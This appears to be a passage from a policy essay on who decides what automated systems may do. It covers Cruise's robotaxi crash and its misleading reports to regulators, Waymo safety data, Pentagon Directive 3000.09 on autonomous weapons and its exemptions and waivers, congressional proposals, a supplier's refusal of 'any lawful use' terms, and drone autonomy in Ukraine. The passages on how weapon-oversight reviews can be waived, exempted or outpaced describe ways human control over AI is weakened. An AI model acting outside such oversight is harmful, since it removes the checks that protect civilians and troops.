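California had a permit system when Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors, expanded in San Francisco. In August 2023 the state's Public Utilities Commission let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout the city at all hours. Later that month, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the Department of Motor Vehicles told the company to halve its fleet.

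On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. According to Cruise, its system classified this as a side collision and pulled the car forward about 20 feet with the woman underneath. She was seriously injured. Fortune (2024) reports that before the end of the month, regulators had alleged that Cruise withheld important details, and California had withdrawn the company's permission to run driverless cars.

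Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the firm found no intent to deceive regulators, but blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to officials. An earlier Fortune article (2024) reports that Cruise staff tried to play officials the full video but never mentioned that the car had dragged the woman. Connection problems kept some officials from seeing all of it. The finding about intent is open to question because Cruise commissioned the report. In November 2024 the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

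The law firm examined the crash and what Cruise told people about it, but not why the company had grown so quickly. The evidence of competitive pressure comes from The New York Times, which reported in November 2023 that insiders blamed a culture that put speed ahead of safety, and that the chief executive wanted to dominate Waymo as Uber had dominated Lyft. This is better evidence of competitive pressure than exists for most companies, but it is the opinion of employees looking back at a failure.

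California responded faster than Arizona could have before Uber's crash, because California had a permit it could suspend. It didn't have to prove that Cruise had acted under competitive pressure. But the permit system hadn't prevented Cruise's crash, and city officials had objected to the expansion.

### Would strict rules let China win?

American officials often justify lighter rules by pointing to competition with China. In April 2025 the transport secretary, Sean Duffy, presented a federal plan to remove regulatory barriers to automated vehicles and said the United States was in a race with China. The argument is that Chinese companies already run large driverless fleets and sell their technology abroad, so if American rules slow American companies, Chinese ones will gain experience faster, win foreign markets and shape global technical standards.

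Companies do learn from driving, and a country that arrives late may have to import the technology. But a federal rule adopted in January 2025 bars Chinese automated driving software from new cars in the United States, starting with the 2027 model year, so an American taxi company that keeps its safety drivers for another year won't lose passengers in Phoenix to a Chinese fleet. It might lose a contract in the Gulf or Europe, where customers may care whether the cars have passed a demanding test at home.

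Under the counterfactual test, if the United States would want driverless cars quickly even if China had none, because they prevent crashes, then competition with China adds little to the case for them. If it would rather wait but is moving quickly because of China, the delegation is driven by competitive pressure, and pedestrians bear extra risk for the sake of an industrial policy. Congress could decide that the policy is worth the risk, but it should do so openly and not by lowering a safety standard. The government could also support companies with research funding or test tracks, which don't require anyone to accept a less safe car.

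### What does waiting cost?

A more serious objection to careful authorisation is that people die while officials deliberate. Almost 40,000 people a year die on American roads. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND modelled the effect of introducing driverless cars when they were 10% safer than the average human driver, rather than waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Over about 30 years, the earlier introduction saved more lives in every scenario, and in many it saved over half a million more.

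Their model was a set of hypothetical scenarios from a time when there was little data. It assumed that cars would improve faster once they were on the road, and that a crash wouldn't turn the public against them. But its basic logic is easy to reproduce. Suppose a country has 1,000 road deaths a year, driverless cars are 80% safer than human drivers, and they take over another 10% of all driving each year for five years.

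| Year | Lives saved if the cars start now | Lives saved if they start a year later |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 80 | 0 |
| **2** | 160 | 80 |
| **3** | 240 | 160 |
| **4** | 320 | 240 |
| **5** | 400 | 320 |
| **Total** | 1,200 | 800 |

The delay results in 400 more deaths, because it pushes back every later stage as well as the first year, when the cars would have saved 80 lives. But if the country could catch up by its second year, for instance by importing cars that had improved elsewhere, the delay would result in only 80 more deaths. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether a pause slows the technology itself or only its arrival in one place. Britain can learn from millions of miles driven in Phoenix and San Francisco, so waiting probably does it less harm than it would have done to the country that went first.

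The evidence that driverless cars are safer has become much stronger since 2017. The UK government cites peer-reviewed research by Waymo covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries, 92% fewer that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. Separate research on insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. Waymo's own later figures, covering 127 million miles to September 2025, show about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries.

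These results are too large to dismiss just because a company with an interest in them supplied the data. Insurance claims, in particular, come from people who want money from Waymo and so have a reason to report a crash. The insurance researchers also compared Waymo's cars with recent human-driven models, many of which have features such as automatic emergency braking, and still found about 86% fewer property claims and about 90% fewer injury claims. The advantage therefore doesn't come only from comparing new cars with old ones.

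There is not yet enough data to tell whether self-driving cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. At the American rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused fewer than one death over 56.7 million miles and about one and a half over 127 million, so even a record of no deaths would be weak evidence. The results also come only from Waymo, so they don't show that a competitor with different sensors and less experience is equally safe. Waymo's record in 2018, for example, would not have shown that Uber's cars were safe.

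The London Assembly Transport Committee wasn't convinced that American results would carry over to London's complicated streets. It also heard Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when driverless taxis arrived there, question the companies' safety claims. These doubts justify testing the cars in London, but they give little reason to expect that an advantage of 80% or 90% would disappear there.

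A different reply is that a rushed launch can cause delay. Suppose that launching immediately carries a 30% chance of a crash that stops all driverless cars for three years, an expected delay of 0.9 years. If a six-month review cuts that chance to 5%, the total expected delay is 0.65 years, so the review gets the cars onto the road sooner on average. If the original chance was only 10%, the immediate launch would be quicker. The record so far doesn't clearly support the 30% figure, because most of the damage from past crashes fell on the company at fault. Uber stopped testing for nine months and Cruise never recovered its driverless taxi business, but Waymo kept carrying passengers in San Francisco throughout the Cruise scandal.

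Driverless fleets also carry a risk that individual drivers don't, because every car runs the same software. In December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles after some had driven past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. A software fault like this can endanger children in several cities on the same morning. Shared software also makes the fault easier to fix everywhere at once, but only if someone notices it. This favours starting in limited areas and reporting incidents quickly over keeping the cars off the road until they are perfect.

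The harm caused by waiting is a strong reason to authorise systems with a good record promptly, but it doesn't justify skipping the decision. A government that looks at the evidence and approves the cars because they will save lives has delegated deliberately. A year's delay because nobody has written the application form is not justified. Legislatures that worry about delay should give regulators enough staff and publish the criteria early, instead of treating a regulator's failure to respond as approval.

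### A design for driving

Four rules would come close to guaranteeing that somebody makes the choice. The combination is a proposal, but parts of each rule already exist.

| Rule | What exists in law | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| **The legislature decides what may be delegated and where** | Britain's Act defines self-driving and gives local authorities a say on taxi-like services. Germany approves each operating area. | British ministers choose the places where a car may drive itself, and a council's silence counts as consent. |
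| **The safety standard ignores rivals' timetables** | Britain's Act compares the cars with careful and competent human drivers. The detailed principles were still a draft in June 2026. | No rule described here stops officials from relaxing a standard to keep up with another country. |
| **Removing a safety driver is a new delegation** | California requires a separate permit. In Britain, a car that needs someone to watch it fails the self-driving test. | Smaller cuts in supervision, such as Uber's from two operators to one, may escape review. |
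| **Permits expire unless renewed** | British passenger permits last for five years at most. | The British authorisation of the vehicle itself has no fixed term. |

Under these rules, a legislature would first decide in public whether driverless taxis may operate, and in which kinds of area. It could vote on a few broad categories, such as motorways, suburbs and city centres, because it lacks the time and expertise to approve individual streets. An elected local body would then have to vote for or against each service. If it missed its deadline, a named minister would have to decide the application and give reasons, so that delay couldn't block a safe service indefinitely.

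The regulator would judge each system against the published standard. The regulator's written decision couldn't rely on what other companies or countries were doing, though it could use their crash data. A company could therefore cite Waymo's safety record, but not the date Waymo launched.

A company that wanted to remove its safety drivers would have to apply again, with evidence from its own cars in that area. The same would be true if it wanted one remote assistant to support 40 cars instead of ten, because that also leaves more of the driving to the system. Regulators would need to set thresholds so that small staffing changes, such as one assistant being out sick, didn't require a new application.

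These rules still allow companies to race for the first permit. A city could reduce that pressure by deciding all applications on the same two dates each year, much as batch auctions slow share trading. A company that finished its tests in March would gain nothing over one that took until May, so neither would have much reason to skip a test to apply a few weeks earlier. But a safe system that was ready for use could sit idle for up to six months, and people might die in crashes it would have prevented. Dates every two or three months would be a reasonable compromise where the evidence of safety is already good.

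A company won't buy a thousand self-driving cars if its permit might not be renewed the following year. A five-year permit would give it time to recover much of the investment, and five years is the maximum term for a British private hire operator's licence. But after five years a city may have few human taxi drivers left, so refusing to renew the only operator's permit would leave passengers stranded. The city could avoid this by licensing several operators whose permits expire in different years.

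## Who decides what a weapon may decide on its own?

In the United States, an autonomous weapon needs approval mainly from senior officials of the organisation that will use it, whereas a company that wants to run driverless taxis in London needs outside consent. Congress decides whether to pay for weapons, but it has passed no general law on which decisions a weapon may make without a person. The main rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. The department first issued the directive in 2012 and can rewrite it on its own.

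### Who picks the target

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, individually or as a specific group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A type of target, such as a model of tank, doesn't count as a specific group. The weapon may still track possible targets, rank them, time the shot and steer itself to the target.

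Suppose a drone films six tanks on a road and an operator fires a missile at that group. The missile is semi-autonomous even if it selects which of the six to hit. If the operator instead sends it to search a valley for any tank of the same model, it is autonomous, because the operator chose only a category of target and left the missile to select the tank. It is still autonomous if the operator watches a video feed and can call off the attack.

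Most autonomous weapons need a senior review. Three officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding (operational use). The table lists the main things they must verify.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| **Who must approve** | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
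| **Human judgement** | The design allows "appropriate levels" of it | Demonstrations have shown that the system and its operators' training allow it |
| **Limits and controls** | The weapon finishes within the time and area its commander intends, or else stops or asks an operator | Trained operators can understand the controls and switch functions on and off |
| **Failures** | The design minimises them and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use |
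| **Testing** | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| **Law** | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a review |

The weapon needs all three approvals each time, so any one of the officials can refuse it. That authority is one condition of deliberate delegation. The directive does much less to make the officials weigh alternatives. They don't have to find that the weapon would choose targets better than a person would, or that the department considered a semi-autonomous version. They could verify every item in the table and still approve a weapon that the department wanted only because another country had one.

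The directive also doesn't define "appropriate levels" of human judgement. A commander who chooses the area, the hours and the type of target may be exercising appropriate judgement even if nobody sees the target before the weapon fires. The directive doesn't require a human operator in the loop, and the senior review exists to approve weapons that engage targets without further human action. Yet according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official said that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop when the military uses autonomous capabilities.

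Tests can give the officials only limited confidence. If a weapon completes 300 test engagements without hitting anything it shouldn't, the testers can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%. A force that used it 5,000 times could still hit the wrong target up to 50 times. The calculation also assumes that combat resembles the tests, but an enemy will look for conditions in which the weapon fails. The directive therefore requires tests against adversaries who adapt, though testers can only include tricks they have thought of.

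### Exemptions and a waiver

Four kinds of weapon don't need senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and that target equipment, not people
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, again by targeting equipment
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for example by disabling its electronics

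The case for exempting defensive weapons is strongest when people are too slow to respond. A missile flying at 300 metres a second reaches a ship 15 kilometres away in 50 seconds. If ten arrive together, one operator has five seconds for each. A navy would want an automatic defence even if people had chosen every incoming missile's target, so this delegation passes the counterfactual test.

The department widened the exemptions in 2023, adding one for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, according to the trade outlet Breaking Defense. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, said that almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as defending the drone. A robot dog carrying supplies could have an autonomous cannon without senior approval and fire on tanks it met. The rule forbids it from targeting people, but tanks usually have crews inside who could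 be killed.

The department also extended the exemption for bases to networked defences, in which the weapon and its supervisor are in different places. If the connection fails during an attack, the weapon may still fire even though nobody can see what it is doing. This could save the people it protects if an enemy jams the network before attacking. But automatic defences also sometimes fire in error, as American Patriot launchers did in 2003.

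The deputy secretary of defense, the department's second-highest official, can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The directive sets no time limit on a waiver and doesn't require the department to tell Congress or the public. The department must still test the weapon and review its legality. A wartime commander who fears falling behind an enemy can easily claim an urgent need, so the department may skip the senior review when the pressure to delegate is greatest.

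The directive guards against drift better than many civilian rules. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. Officials must also document why a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding. But the list of changes doesn't mention staffing. If one operator supervised 50 drones instead of five, the drones would have more real authority, even if their software and targets stayed the same. Uber made a similar staffing change when it cut the number of operators per car from two to one.

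### Has anyone used the review?

In March 2019, more than six years after the directive was first issued, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. Breaking Defense inferred that either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review, or the deputy secretary had waived it for any that did.

Officials have since become more secretive. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the department repeatedly declined over months to say whether any weapon had gone through the revised process. One senior official said in August 2023 that the department had started the process but that the details were classified. It is therefore unclear whether the three officials have ever refused a weapon.

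A low number of reviews wouldn't by itself show that the rule had failed. Some programmes may have left target selection with an operator to avoid the review. If so, the rule kept those decisions with people without anyone having to refuse a weapon. Other programmes may have stayed in the experimental phase, which the directive doesn't cover, or qualified for an exemption. The department could help outsiders tell these cases apart by publishing how many weapons it reviewed, refused and exempted each year, and how many waivers it granted. An enemy would learn very little from those numbers about what any weapon can do.

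Several experts told Breaking Defense that the 2023 version made approval easier, because it set out the steps clearly and created a working group to advise on them. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought it gave programme managers a green light. Mary Wareham, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, said it "facilitates" autonomous weapons and was not a policy of self-restraint. The choice to field a weapon can still be deliberate when approval is easier, because a clear procedure also makes it harder to field one without anyone deciding to.

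### An order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered a new version of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives the defence secretary, whom the administration calls the secretary of war, 90 days to update it and requires a review every year. The deadline was 3 September, but the department doesn't appear to have published a revision by early December. It is therefore too early to tell whether the order will change the senior review, the exemptions or the waiver.

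The memorandum says the update aims for "the deliberate adoption of AI systems" that respect the chain of command. It also tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It opens by blaming earlier administrations for slowing adoption while competitors kept deploying military AI with little regard for human oversight.

Official documents on delegation rarely mention rivals as openly as this memorandum does. But it also gives reasons that would hold without rivals, such as protecting American troops and making strikes more precise so that fewer civilians die.

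The memorandum's stated goal of "a decisive and enduring AI advantage" makes the counterfactual test hard to apply, because a government that wants to be ahead might automate just as quickly even if its competitors stopped. The memorandum doesn't address whether the United States would accept a rule that bound everyone.

A yearly review would make someone re-examine the rules before practice moved far from them. The Republican senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be outdated within six months, and that any revision has to consider what adversaries are doing. He is right that old rules can fit new weapons badly, but if each review responds to what rivals did the previous year, it could loosen the rules every time without anyone choosing where to stop.

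### Gallego's objections

A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, that a rushed update could cause friendly fire and civilian deaths. He asked what would happen if an autonomous weapon killed people in a country that hosts American forces. That country might close its bases or airspace to them, so an adversary would have reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing people there.

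This argument is useful because it doesn't depend on moral objections to autonomous weapons. A general who cares only about winning would still want to keep the bases. The argument also makes rivalry, usually cited as a reason to delegate, a reason for caution, since an unreliable weapon can give the enemy an advantage.

Gallego asked six questions and requested answers by 26 June. The questions covered safeguards against friendly fire and harm to local civilians, whether the department had studied enemy manipulation, whether allies had been told about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether the group developing these weapons had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. The following week, before the deadline, he told NOTUS that he had not yet heard back.

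Michael Horowitz, who ran the early survey experiment on autonomous weapons, later worked at the Pentagon and oversaw the 2023 revision. He told NOTUS that he was less worried about the update because he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons. But military self-interest is a better safeguard against friendly fire than against civilian harm, because soldiers have more reason to reject a weapon that might kill them than to detect errors that harm foreign civilians, who may be far away and unable to complain. Horowitz still wanted Congress to pass a law making people central to decisions to use force.

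### What the Senate committee wanted to put into law

A statute would be harder to change than a directive, because a president can order a new directive in 90 days but repealing a law takes another act of Congress. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee added rules on autonomous weapons to its draft of the annual defence bill. The rules largely follow a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them.

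The draft would write the existing review process into law and add criteria for testing. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene, stop it and take manual control. The department would also have to keep records of the data and logic a weapon used to select targets. If an autonomous drone destroyed an ambulance, investigators could use these records to check whether it had misidentified the vehicle or had correctly followed a rule that was too broad. Engineers would have to improve the software if the drone had misidentified the vehicle, while the commander or the lawyers would have to answer for a rule that was too broad.

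An incident repository would collect system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses matter because they are more common than disasters and can reveal the same faults. But a repository works only if units report honestly, and a unit that expects punishment for a near miss has a reason not to report it.

The committee gave much of the testing work to the Pentagon's independent test office, whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technologies. The draft would therefore regulate how the military delegates decisions to weapons while encouraging it to delegate more.

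A central principle of the Senate draft is that commanders and operators keep "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force, but this doesn't guarantee that they make the decision. Britain's law on self-driving cars shifts responsibility away from the person inside the car, while the Senate draft would leave it with a commander even when the weapon selects the target. This gives commanders a good reason to refuse weapons they don't trust. If they can't refuse, they may take the blame for a system that more senior officials chose.

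Other senators wanted different rules. Adam Schiff proposed his own design and safety requirements in the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Mark Kelly added a provision to the defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). NOTUS reports that the Senate bill would also forbid using AI to plan attacks without appropriate levels of human judgement, but that it doesn't specify what this judgement would involve.

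### The nuclear ban

The committee's draft most clearly reserves a decision for humans in the case of nuclear weapons. The draft would prohibit using AI and autonomous systems for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023.

Guidance under a 2024 memorandum by President Biden barred U.S. agencies from removing the human in the loop for actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. NSPM-11 rescinded both the memorandum and the guidance. This shows how easily one president can withdraw another's restriction, though it doesn't mean that anyone has handed a launch decision to AI.

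The ban would cover the decision but not necessarily the information used to make it. Suppose an AI system reports that missiles are approaching and recommends a response, and a president has ten minutes to act and no independent way to check. The president would still have formal authority over the launch, but the system's output would largely determine the decision. The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal for a separate ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons.

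### What happened to the bill

None of these clauses is law yet. The House passed its version of the bill in July. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text it described as negotiated, and the House also released a text that day. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the two sides still had differences to settle.

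It is unclear which of the June clauses will survive. The procurement and research parts of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) have sections on autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships and standards for autonomous defences against small drones, but none of their section headings mentions a senior review, an incident repository or nuclear launch. This is weak evidence that Congress dropped the clauses, because defence bills often put rules on AI and nuclear weapons in later parts. Outside groups were still lobbying for the clauses in the autumn, including the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026).

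### Does targeting software count as a weapon?

Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapon systems, and it excludes cyber tools and unarmed vehicles. The bomb is the weapon, so software that recommends buildings for a pilot to bomb may fall outside the directive, even though the software could have a large influence on who dies.

NOTUS cites reports that Anthropic's model Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran in 2026. American forces also mistakenly struck a girls' school that they had labelled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. The mistake doesn't establish that an AI system chose the school, and old data can mislead human planners too.

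A thousand attacks in a day is one every 86 seconds, but that figure doesn't show how carefully people reviewed them. If 20 officers had each spent a full 12-hour shift checking targets, they would have had about 14 minutes for each attack. Two officers would have had less than a minute and a half. Without the staffing figures, outsiders can't tell whether the officers made the decisions or approved them by habit.

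Lawmakers or the department could bring this software under the directive by defining a weapon system to include software that identifies or ranks targets. The directive's rules on testing, training and clear controls would then apply to it, but a senior review wouldn't be required unless the department also changed an exemption. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the review, and the directive counts a weapon that suggests and prioritises targets as semi-autonomous if an operator selects among them. A new definition would therefore need to come with a test of whether the operator really selects the targets, including how much time and evidence the operator has.

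The definition would also need limits. Commanders use maps, weather forecasts and translation software to plan attacks, and treating all of these as weapons would overwhelm the reviewers. The definition could cover only software that proposes particular people or objects for attack. Even then, developers may update such software every few weeks, so the department would have to decide which updates needed new tests.

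Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the directive's terms instead of replacing them. One advantage is that programme managers already know the existing categories. But at least one bill before the U.S. Congress reuses the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon almost word for word, so Congress could write the gap for targeting software into law.

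### What lawyers check

Many countries have no equivalent of the senior review, but international law requires most of them to check whether a new weapon is legal. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, applies when a member state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit using it in some or all circumstances. A "method of warfare" can be broader than a weapon, so a state could reasonably review targeting software under this article even if the state's own rules didn't define it as a weapon.

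The United States hasn't ratified the protocol, but it began reviewing its weapons in 1974, before the protocol existed. Under Directive 3000.09, lawyers must review the purchase or modification of semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones, so a weapon exempt from senior review still needs a legal review. Sweden also started in 1974 and uses a standing committee. In Britain, military lawyers at the Ministry of Defence's doctrine centre carry out the reviews.

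Lawyers reviewing a weapon ask whether a treaty bans it, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can aim it at military targets and limit its effects. The last question is hard to answer for an autonomous weapon because the answer depends on where the army uses it. A system that reliably recognises tanks in an empty desert may confuse them with construction vehicles in a city, so the lawyers might approve it only for the desert. If engineers later retrain it on new data, it may behave differently, and the old review might no longer be reliable.

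Article 36 of Additional Protocol I has weak enforcement. The state reviews its own weapon, it doesn't have to publish the result, and no international body checks the review. Only a minority of the protocol's members are known to have a regular review procedure. A government in a hurry can also choose lawyers who are likely to agree with it, as departments do with other kinds of legal advice.

Even a thorough legal review determines only whether a weapon is lawful. Ministers or generals still decide whether to delegate decisions to it. Lawyers could object to Robodebt because its calculation had no legal basis. But no general rule of international law currently forbids a weapon from selecting its own targets, so a lawyer who prefers that people choose targets may still have to conclude that the weapon is lawful.

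### Can a supplier refuse?

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. The Arms Control Association reports that Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what the association calls unprecedented coercive actions. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company challenged the label in court.

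Anthropic's limit on weapons was stricter than the government's. Directive 3000.09 allows fully autonomous weapons after a review, or without one if an exemption or waiver applies. The company was in effect trying to reserve for people a decision that no American law required them to make.

There is a good democratic argument against letting a supplier set the terms of war. Voters can remove a president but not a company's directors, so the supplier would have power without having to answer for it. An army also can't safely depend on software that the supplier might switch off in the middle of an operation. But a company that refuses to build something doesn't decide whether the government may have it. The company may also know better than its customer how often its model makes mistakes, and a senior review should consider an engineer's warning that a model isn't reliable enough to choose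 targets.

NSPM-11 treats a supplier's refusal mainly as a threat. It requires agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend, or disable or materially change it without the government's approval. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency may make an exception for up to a year, but its head must report it to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. These controls are tighter than those the 2023 directive places on a waiver for an autonomous weapon.

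A ban on remote shutdown needn't prevent a company from negotiating limits before it signs. But the memorandum makes refusal costly, because agencies must also bring in the most advanced models from several suppliers. Suppose two suppliers both want to keep a ban on autonomous weapons in their contracts. If both insist, the government accepts the ban and each earns 5. If only one gives way, it gets the whole contract, worth 10, but loses 2 because some of its staff and customers object, leaving 8, and the other gets nothing. If both give way, each gets 5 and loses 2, leaving 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by giving way whatever the other does, yet both end up with less than if they had both insisted.

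The suppliers could agree to refuse together, but this would raise the antitrust problem that Felstead describes for a joint pause in AI development. The government could also bypass both suppliers, because the memorandum allows agencies to adapt open-source models or develop their own. A developer that has already published a model can't easily stop an army from using it.

A supplier's refusal can delay the delegation of a decision to AI and make the public aware of it, as Anthropic's did, but it doesn't reliably keep the decision with people. Congress could do that more effectively by requiring by law that people make the decision. An "any lawful use" clause would then exclude delegating it to AI in every supplier's contract, and no company would lose business to a less cautious competitor by refusing.

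## Can limits on autonomous weapons hold when rivals delegate?

A law requiring people to choose every target would bind American suppliers but not Russia or China, and a general preparing to fight either country would still worry that the enemy's weapons might be faster. The war in Ukraine is the best evidence so far on how justified that worry is.

### How jamming rewards autonomy

Most drones depend on a radio link to a human operator, who flies them and chooses what they hit. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, explain in *Defining Autonomy* that most of these drones crash or drift off course when jamming, hills or distance cut the link. A drone that could find and attack a target by itself wouldn't need the link.

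Suppose an army sends 100 remotely controlled drones against enemy vehicles. Jamming stops 70, and half of the other 30 hit a vehicle, so the army gets 15 hits. If the drones chose their own targets, the army would lose only 10 on the way, and a third of the other 90 would hit a vehicle. Delegating would therefore double the army's hits to 30, even though the drones would aim less accurately than its pilots.

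Autonomy would also reduce the number of people needed for drone strikes. Bondar and Mande write that one strike with a first-person-view drone, which the pilot steers through its camera, typically takes three to six people, including an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to attack. A thousand such strikes at once would take 3,000 to 6,000 people.

An army can get some of these benefits without delegating the choice of target. An operator can choose a tank while the link still works, and the drone can steer itself over the last few hundred metres if jamming then cuts the link. The American directive would class this drone as semi-autonomous. This does not work if the jamming starts before the operator can see a target.

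### What the two sides have fielded

Software that recognises targets or helps a drone navigate is already routine in Ukraine, according to Bondar and Mande. They are less clear about weapons that work alone. They first say that nobody has fielded a drone that is fully autonomous from start to finish, and that Russia has come closest with its V2U, but later say that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. They may mean that the V2U can attack by itself but can't plan a mission. A cautious conclusion is that some Russian drones may select their own targets, while people still choose most targets on both sides.

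The number of drones is a poor guide to how many decisions the Russian and Ukrainian armies have delegated to AI. Drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides, and in October 2025 Russia's air campaign against Ukrainian cities used about 5,300 Shahed-type drones and 222 missiles. But a basic Shahed isn't an autonomous weapon, because a person chooses its target and enters the coordinates before launch.

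Russian and Ukrainian officials have both left room to delegate more. In September 2026 Russia told other governments that human control helps ensure compliance with the law of war, but that each state should decide what form it takes, according to an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, told the Associated Press in 2023 that fully autonomous drones were a logical and inevitable next step. By calling the step inevitable, Fedorov implied that it wasn't a free choice, though he may also have welcomed it.

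### Can the United States afford to deliberate?

Bondar and Mande argue that the United States can't match Russia's learning rate "by deliberating". When an army uses a system in combat, it discovers faults, engineers correct them, and soldiers test the new version within weeks. An army that waits for a finished product misses these lessons, so caution also puts it at a military disadvantage.

But their best example doesn't involve much delegation. Ukraine's battlefield software, Delta, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in the Donbas. As units asked for more, it gained features such as live video, secure messaging and ways to keep drones from colliding. Most of this is decision support. Delta's success is good evidence that short cycles between soldiers and programmers work, but it doesn't show that an army fights better when people stop choosing targets.

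Bondar and Mande also want the United States to start experimenting in its own exercises, where it controls the conditions. A country can experiment this way and still require a decision before it fields a weapon. How often it reviews the weapon matters more than whether it reviews it at all. If engineers release an update every two weeks, one 60-day review delays the weapon by about four updates, but a 60-day review of every update would leave the army with six updates a year instead of 26.

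The Pentagon is creating an Autonomous Warfare Command to move faster on autonomous warfare. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced it on 30 September and cited Ukraine as evidence that forces need a system built to adapt (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). The command is meant to bring scattered drone programmes together under a four-star officer and reach an initial capability by 1 October 2027. It needs legislation, but according to an internal memo of 30 November, the secretary can delegate available authorities if Congress doesn't act (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

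The command's mission includes drones that people fly remotely, so these plans don't establish that it will let weapons select targets. But a command with its own budget, suppliers and career paths would have reasons to keep automating even if Russia stopped. It could also make it easier to assign responsibility for delegation, since one officer would answer for practices now spread across several services.

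### Are the armies in a prisoner's dilemma?

Jamming complicates the counterfactual test. If Russia reliably kept people choosing every target but went on jamming, Ukraine would still want drones that don't need a radio link. Ukraine would then be delegating because of Russian jamming rather than Russian autonomous weapons, so its delegation wouldn't count as pressure-driven under the test.

An outnumbered army might also reject a common rule that keeps people in every strike. Suppose each drone strike takes three people, and one side has 12,000 people for strikes while the other has 3,000. The larger army can carry out 4,000 strikes at once and the smaller one 1,000. If autonomous drones let each side launch as many as its factories supply, say 5,000, the smaller army catches up, so it prefers that both sides delegate.

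Other uses, such as drones that search a whole district for foot soldiers, look more like a prisoner's dilemma. Each army would gain by having the drones, but both would be worse off if both had them, partly because the drones would also attack civilians and friendly troops by mistake. If the drones were so unreliable that each army wanted them only if its enemy had them, the armies would be in an assurance game.

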